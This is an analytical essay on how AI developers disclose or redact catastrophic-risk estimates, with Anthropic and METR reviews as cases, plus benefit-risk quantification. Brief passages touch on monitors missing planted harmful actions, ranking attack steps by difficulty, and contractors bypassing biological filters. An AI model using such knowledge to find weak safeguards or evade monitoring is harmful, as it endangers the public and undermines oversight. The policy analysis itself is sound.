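Developers withhold information to protect trade secrets, keep their own systems secure, avoid helping attackers and obey the law. Any of these reasons might apply to a risk estimate, the risk model behind it, or only some of the inputs.

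A developer's trade secrets are mostly the inputs to its models. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) expects companies to be wary of publishing training dates, computing power and descriptions of their data, because rivals could infer costs and release plans. Some of this information is hardly secret, since satellite images often show how a data centre gets its power. A risk estimate reveals much less, but it can still help rivals. If a developer's estimate for cyberattacks jumped from 0.4% to 1.3% a year when it had released nothing new, rivals would guess that it had a much better unreleased model. The developer could delay publishing the estimate until it released the model, but its staff might already be using the model by then.

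Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's work is partly commercial and partly about safety. Its chief executive wants the industry to slow down, so keeping rivals from speeding up serves both aims, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision. Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. These documents are seldom detailed enough to copy from. That is a reason to publish more detail about methods for monitoring models than about methods for training them faster.

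Security concerns also apply mainly to inputs. A developer can say that its monitoring misses 2% of planted harmful actions without telling an intruder much, but adding that nearly all the misses occur in one internal tool would show the intruder which tool to target. Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell governments which measures it uses and which level it has reached on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

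Legal duties usually protect particular facts, such as personal data or the terms of a contract. Occasionally they limit what a company can put into its risk model, as well as what it can publish. OpenAI, for example, says that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. A government laboratory could do the classified part of the analysis and give the company a single probability. Fear of being sued may well discourage a company from publishing a number, but it isn't a legal duty to keep the number secret.

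### How a risk model can help an attacker

The remaining reason, avoiding help to attackers, is the one most likely to rule out publishing the risk model itself. A model of deliberate misuse divides an attack into steps and estimates how hard each one is. For example, if an attack has four steps with success chances of 90%, 80%, 5% and 70%, the whole attack succeeds about 2.5% of the time. Making the first step certain would increase this only to 2.8%, while raising the third to 50% would increase it to 25%. These estimates would help a defender see that the third step is the one to guard, but they would also show an attacker where to spend money or ask an AI model for help.

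The ranking of the steps in a risk model could be an information hazard even if every fact in the model is already public, because working out the ranking takes expertise that few attackers have. Unfortunately, the ranking is also the part of a sensitivity analysis that critics most want. The harm from publishing it depends on the subject. Criminals who practise extortion already know from experience which parts are hard, so they would learn little from a risk model of extortion. A risk model of biological weapons could do more harm, because far fewer people know which parts are hard.

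Removing one figure may not be enough. If the developer in this example published the 2.5% total and the figures for the three easier steps, anyone could divide the total by the product of those three and recover the missing 5%. The developer would have to withhold the figures for at least two steps or give the total as a broad range. Successive reports can also leak information. If a company reports that its new model is better at one named step, and that the total risk has doubled as a result, readers learn that the step was a serious obstacle and is now a smaller one.

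The yearly total is much safer to publish, because it combines how many people try, how often they succeed and how much the safeguards prevent, and an attacker can't separate these. The chance that a determined group would succeed is riskier to publish, since a high figure might encourage such a group to try.

Some developers already publish the outline of a threat but withhold the steps. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta described threat scenarios in its 2025 framework but deliberately left out how each could be carried out, citing the balance between transparency and security. That reason would not stop Meta from publishing a probability for a whole scenario. Anthropic's policy at the time mentioned a list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but the company shared the list only with selected organisations,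 such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. After 2001, the US nuclear regulator similarly withheld its plant models but kept publishing most of its colour ratings.

### What the rules allow

Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to be open about their safety work unless the added danger, or the loss of commercial secrets, would outweigh the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted bodies such as their own governments, "as appropriate". Belfield stresses that the exception requires weighing the harm of disclosure against its benefits, so commercial sensitivity alone isn't enough. But each company does this weighing itself, and the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic signed them. In the letter to Byrne, White calls the secrecy a trade-off that the company continues to assess, but doesn't explain how it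 weighed the two sides.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public can't obtain through records requests. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

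Under the EU's code of practice, the regulator receives more information than the public. Signatories send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential.

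OpenAI uses one public document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both California's and the EU's rules. It is the framework that California law requires, and in the EU it serves as the public summary of a fuller framework. Omissions are harder to notice in a summary than on a redacted page, because a summary doesn't show where material was left out.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish a probability, so a company could give the AI Office a range of 0.2% to 1% and tell the public only that the risk was acceptable, without redacting anything.

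### Anthropic's redaction policy

Under its safety framework, Anthropic's reasons for redacting a risk report "include but are not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July 2026, the framework has also required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. It says its February report already met this standard.

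A report counts as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important to judging the overall risk, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. Any of Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the framework, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement. A significantly redacted report that covers a highly capable model must have an external review, even if the Trust doesn't request one.

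Anthropic also relies on its staff to object if the public version leaves out too much. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information important to its risk assessment was sensitive enough to restrict further as the company grew. The change may be sensible for security, but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

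In a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The framework specifically rules out hiding material from them just because it is sensitive or might leak. They then comment on four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic has redacted, and how much;
- whether they agree with its stated reasons;
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency;
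- whether any redaction is material to a substantive disagreement between them and the company.

The last test misses redactions that support a conclusion everyone accepts. Suppose reviewers agree that a risk is low, but only because of an experiment that the public version leaves out. The redaction isn't material to any disagreement, because there is none, yet readers of the public version have no good reason to share the reviewers' confidence. METR's own practice is better. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information, including findings that Anthropic accepted.

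### What METR reported about redactions

The redactions METR has encountered range from minor to severe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report containing five passages that were missing from the public version. In its assessment of four developers' internal AI agents, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

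According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that section of the February report had no specific redactions for the reviewers to comment on. But Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A duty to mark redactions doesn't cover this evidence, because it was never in the report.

In November, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers most need to see this kind of evidence, because another competent team might interpret it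 differently. They could more safely have relied on METR to report a simple count.

### Three levels of disclosure

Tiered disclosure would make these arrangements more systematic. Jackson and colleagues say that progress in AI risk modelling depends partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure". Developer A's estimate in the extortion example could be disclosed in tiers as follows, using an invented range.

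| Who | What they receive | In the extortion example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The estimate, its range and definitions, and a note of everything withheld, with reasons | $67 million a year, plausibly $10 million to $400 million, compared with no AI |
| External reviewers | The full risk model, the experts' reasoning, the code and the test results | The chance of success at each step, and how often each safeguard failed |
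| The regulator | Everything, with the power to demand more | Raw logs, and the names of vendors whose staff bypass the filters |

All three groups must receive parts of the same assessment. Reviewers could check this by rerunning the risk model. If they got $90 million instead of $67 million, they could publish that result and the kind of input that explained the difference, without revealing how hard any step was.

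Some bodies, such as parliamentary committees, don't fit clearly into a tier. Byrne (2026) replied to White's refusal the same day, asking for the full METR report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a case for keeping material out of print "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. This answers White's reason well, since rivals would learn nothing from a report that the committee kept to itself. Anthropic might still fear a leak, although under its framework that fear is not a valid reason to withhold material from its own reviewers. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little power to enforce this against a company based abroad. The European Commission can require an AI company to hand over documents and fine it for refusing.

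Sharing secrets with more people gives them more ways to leak. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public material to information that only a few staff may see. METR has also been attacked. In March 2026 someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Holding the secrets of five developers would make a reviewer a more attractive target. Reviewers could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and taking away only their conclusions.

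### Trusting the reviewer

Critics can object that tiered disclosure only requires the public to trust a reviewer instead of a company. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators such as METR not to lie, but wants those scientists to see enough evidence to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Otherwise they can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can hire the friendly one. Even METR, when it investigated an OpenAI incident, published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used.

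One remedy is to appoint two reviewers who work separately and publish their conclusions at the same time. A regulator could also test reviewers by planting errors in a practice file, much as SaferAI falsified three of the probabilities it sent to a specialist.

Secrets also lose their value at different rates. A training method that gives a company an advantage in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029, whereas the hardest step in making a weapon may stay hard for decades. A regulator could therefore require developers to release material redacted for commercial reasons after, say, three years, and keep hazardous details secret. Outsiders could then compare a reviewer's old verdicts with the evidence behind them. California's five-year retention rule would keep the material long enough, though the law doesn't require anyone to release it. The release would come too late to affect the original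 decision, but reviewers who expected it would have reason to be careful.

The public would still need to place some trust in the reviewers, as it does in an auditor who signs a company's accounts. Without reviewers, it would have to take the developer's word for the hidden evidence.

### Hiding what is embarrassing

The other objection is that companies will use security or trade secrets as an excuse to hide bad news. Anthropic's August report shows why people worry, because only the private version included the company's admission that AI might already be more than doubling the pace of its research. That admission contains no instructions for making a weapon and would not obviously help a competitor train a model.

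Anthropic's public statement that the factor was still below two matched its best guess. According to Brinsa, the company thought that guess was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers did not see how uncertain the guess was, even though that uncertainty could affect whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

A rule against redacting the estimate, its range or the developer's judgement about a threshold would have prevented this. Developers could still redact the evidence. The rule would be easy to follow, since companies rarely need to hide their conclusions to protect trade secrets and security or to withhold dangerous details.

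The episode also shows that a second tier of disclosure can inform the public. METR could report publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold because METR had read the private report and Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions.

Reviewers are less able to catch evidence that a company never gives them. They should therefore be able to ask what a report omits as well as what it redacts, and to say publicly when a company declines to answer. A regulator could also search the company's records itself. For instance, the contractors' conversations that had bypassed Anthropic's biological filters would not have appeared under any redaction in the February report, because the company didn't yet know about the gap.

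## Whether numbers make the tradeoff between benefit and risk visible

When a developer publishes a numeric risk tolerance, readers can work out roughly how much good its systems would have to do to justify the risk. Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of 1 in a million that its models cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. That is 10 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the risk costs society $100 million a year, and the benefits would have to exceed that. If the company accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 instead, there are 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the benefits would have to exceed $10 billion a year.

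A company could call either risk "very low", and a reader with only those words would not know which of the two sums the benefits had to exceed.

### Estimates and value judgements

| Step | Figure | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly chance the company accepts | 1 in a million | Value judgement |
| Deaths if the disaster happens | 10 million | Estimate |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | Value judgement, informed by what people pay for safety |
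| Multiplying the three together | $100 million a year | Value judgement that only the average matters |
| Yearly benefits to compare with this | Not given | Estimate, plus a judgement about whose benefits count |

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The $10 million is therefore a value for reducing small risks across many people, not the price of any particular person's life. British officials use roughly £2 million, which would cut the $100 million to about $25 million.

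Readers can also do the calculation without choosing a value for a life. The company with the 1-in-10,000 limit might, for example, decline to spend $200 million a year on safeguards that would halve the risk. Those safeguards would have prevented 500 expected deaths a year, so the company would have decided that preventing a death isn't worth $400,000. It might have a good reason, such as doubt that the safeguards would work, but critics would know to ask for it.

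### Why an average can mislead

In this example, an expected 1,000 deaths a year means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that 10 million people die, and no deaths otherwise. The expected figure would be the same for a steady toll of 1,000 deaths a year, such as a country's road deaths. Many people would consider the rare catastrophe worse, because a society can absorb a steady loss but may not recover from a sudden one. The $10 million value also comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, which reveal little about what they would pay to prevent the collapse of their country.

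A few very bad results can also account for most of an average, as they did in the extortion example. For some dangers, the average depends mainly on the largest disaster the analyst includes. If a disaster ten times as deadly is only five times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before. The economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument about climate change in 2009.

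### Limits and cost tests in Britain

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must adopt any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

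HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk is worth about £9,300. But a company can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE has not fixed how many times the benefit that cost must be. If it were ten times, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

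This test compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. It doesn't cover whether the plant's products are worth the remaining risk. HSE makes that judgment for whole classes of activity through its outer limits, much as American regulators do for reactors through the nuclear safety goals.

Limits on risk to individuals, however, are a poor guide to catastrophes. If AI had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people somewhere in the world, the average person's yearly chance of dying from it would be 1 in 8 million, well within HSE's "broadly acceptable" range. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which an event that kills 50 or more people at one site is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaling that limit in proportion to 10 million deaths, which is far beyond its purpose, would give 1 in a billion a year, and the AI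 risk would be 100,000 times higher than that.

### Drug approval without a score

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also weighs benefit against risk, but mostly without adding them up. Its reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row they give the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. A written assessment brings the four rows together. Reviewers may use quantitative models in support, but the FDA doesn't require a single score.

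The case of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, shows how numbers can let readers see a tradeoff between benefit and risk. In February 2005 its makers suspended sales after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Investigators estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. In a trial, the drug had reduced relapses by about two-thirds. Patients told an FDA advisory committee that they wanted the choice, and in 2006 the agency let the drug return under strict controls.

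People could understand the FDA's decision without converting relapses and brain infections into dollars. The benefit and the risk were both quantified, and the patients who took the risk were also the ones who stood to benefit. A patient who disagreed with the FDA's judgement could refuse the drug.

### What Anthropic publishes about benefits

Under its safety framework, Anthropic must include a "risk-benefit determination" in each risk report, explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

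In February, Anthropic concluded that its work to date did "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It described three: promoting useful applications in fields such as medicine, making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, and informing the public and governments about AI. The few figures it gave, such as a 70% to 75% discount for nonprofits, measure activity rather than how much anyone gained. Anthropic did not say by how much it had passed the test, or what level of risk would have made it fail.

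According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office use Claude to write their report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security teams have used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These are real benefits, but they are measured in different units, and neither can be compared with a chance of catastrophe until someone estimates how many lives they save or how much damage they prevent.

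In August Anthropic again concluded that it passed the test. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits it listed included delaying the release of Mythos Preview, supporting some safety laws, and having robust safeguards. Safeguards have already lowered the risk estimate, so listing their protection as a benefit would count it twice, although the example they set for other companies is a separate benefit. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but points out that the company can't be objective about whether its own work is worthwhile.

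### A calculation Anthropic nearly makes

Anthropic has some of the figures for a fuller comparison. It disclosed in February that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when deciding which dangers to prioritise. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the event itself would cost tens of trillions.

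Anthropic also gives rough odds for novel biological and chemical weapons. It puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives odds of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic cites totals of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

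The company expects such an attack to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. If COVID-19 cost $20 trillion, the attack would cost $200 trillion, and the expected damage would be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. That range covers attacks by anyone. If Anthropic's models were responsible for 1% of the risk, their share would be between $10 million and $4 billion a year.

That range is too wide to settle whether the benefits are large enough, but it is more informative than the word "low". It also gives critics specific estimates to dispute. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is much too low for large nations that expected to succeed, and the estimated chance of use is too low given the history of accidents. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as the high end, because the uncertainty about the whole argument is greater than the ranges suggest.

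### The appeal to marginal risk

A developer can also argue that a risk is acceptable because withholding its own model would barely reduce that risk. Anthropic's framework allows this argument, with conditions. If the company judges that the risk across the industry is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must disclose how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework.

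Anthropic didn't need the argument in February, because it rated the risks low even when it assumed that every developer had models and practices like its own. Its August ratings of "low" would not trigger the conditions either. But the framework doesn't define "high", so outsiders can't tell how much the risk would have to rise before the extra disclosures were required.

The choice of baseline affects benefits as much as risks. If a model gives its users $5 billion of value a year, but they could get $4.8 billion of that from rival models, only $200 million counts as a benefit in a marginal comparison. Anthropic followed this principle in February, when it set out to describe only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. It also acknowledged that its success may speed up other developers, an effect that neither side of the comparison captured, and it was unsure whether this made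 the world safer or more dangerous.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), the economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept to get richer. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

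Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of death therefore costs them about 6% of a year's consumption, while AI offers 10%, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk then costs as much as 10% growth is worth:

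Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more, which economists measure with the parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing whether the person is poor or rich. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

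| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The same reasoning therefore supports either accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction or running a brief, cautious experiment. The risk estimate matters as much. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the equation would be 5, which is below today's 6, and society should not start at all, whatever the value of γ.

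When γ is above 1, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, which would justify at most a one-off 14% chance of extinction. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lets them live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. If AI halved the death rate, a one-off risk of around 25% could be acceptable even with γ at 2 or 3.

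The 10% and 1% are illustrations, not forecasts. The simple model also assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that society cannot make AI safer by spending money or waiting. It is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two people can agree on everything about an AI system and still differ about γ, which depends partly on evidence about how people behave and partly on a judgment about how much additional wealth matters.

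### What has no number

Putting figures on part of a decision can make people neglect the rest. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that mathematical evidence in trials could lead to the "dwarfing of soft variables". In decisions about AI, a dollar estimate of the damage from cyberattacks could distract from a loss of privacy or a concentration of political power. People can overlook some benefits in the same way, since it is easier to count hours saved than to value a scientific discovery.

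Analysts can reduce this problem by stating how large the missing item would have to be to change the answer. If the benefits come to $12 billion a year and the measured risks to $10 billion, unmeasured harms of more than $2 billion a year would reverse the conclusion. People can debate whether a loss of privacy is that serious without agreeing on an exact price. This works only if the analysts list what they left out, and it doesn't help someone who believes no amount of money could justify a particular harm.

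### Who gains and who bears the risk

Totals also don't show who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. Suppose an AI system brings $12 billion a year to a million shareholders and heavy users, and imposes an expected $10 billion in harm on 8 billion people. The net benefit is $2 billion. On average, each person in the first group gains $12,000, while everyone else bears an expected harm of $1.25 and gets nothing in return. They haven't agreed to this, and unlike the patients who wanted natalizumab, they can't refuse.

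Axios reported in August that Anthropic used its Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Outsiders share whatever catastrophic risk the model poses, but they benefit only indirectly, through the products and research it helps Anthropic produce.

A developer could answer this objection better with a breakdown by group, published alongside its estimate, than with a single total. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly calls for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. Even a complete breakdown would not show whether the distribution was fair, but it would make it harder for a company to describe its benefits as society's if most went to its customers and owners.

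### Political choices that look technical

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict calculation less because it is accurate than because outsiders don't trust their judgement. He describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." A rule that anyone can follow protects an official from accusations of bias.

One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, so it developed increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers, whose authority was more secure, also calculated costs and benefits but could rely more openly on their own judgement.

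An AI developer has no public mandate to decide how much risk the world should bear, so it has a similar reason to present its decision as the result of a calculation. A limit of 1 in 10,000 can look like an engineering standard even if a few executives chose it.

Porter's history also supports the opposite side of the argument, because opponents could attack the Corps's projects by attacking its figures. Something similar happened in 1995, when economists contributing to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in poor countries at a tenth or less of deaths in rich ones, because people there could afford to pay less for safety. Delegates from developing countries objected, and the panel's summary for policymakers distanced itself from the figures. The economists had presented a moral choice as economics, but because the numbers were in print, the delegates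 could identify that choice and reject it. If a developer labelled its limit as a value judgement and named who made it, critics would not have to uncover the choice themselves.

### When words are enough

A verbal account can show a tradeoff as well as numbers can when one option is better in every respect, or when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit and can refuse both. It may be clearer than numbers when the estimates are so uncertain that they would support any decision. To be useful, it has to specify what the developer gave up, who bears the remaining risk and what evidence would change the decision.

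Anthropic's February discussion of novel weapons partly meets this standard. The company explained that extending its strongest filters to every relevant use could seriously harm society by slowing beneficial research in the life sciences. It also said it wasn't clear whether the benefits of any way of bringing the risk to a very low level would outweigh the drawbacks. Readers could see the considerations on each side and that the company was unsure. Mowshowitz reports that by August, Anthropic had put strict filters on everything biological for the more capable Mythos 5.

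Readers can't tell from either account how much research the company was giving up or how much risk it was removing. If the filters prevented 150 expected deaths a year from attacks but delayed treatments that would have saved 100 people, they would be worth having on this measure. If the figures were reversed, the filters would cause more deaths than they prevented, yet Anthropic could have described both cases in the same words.
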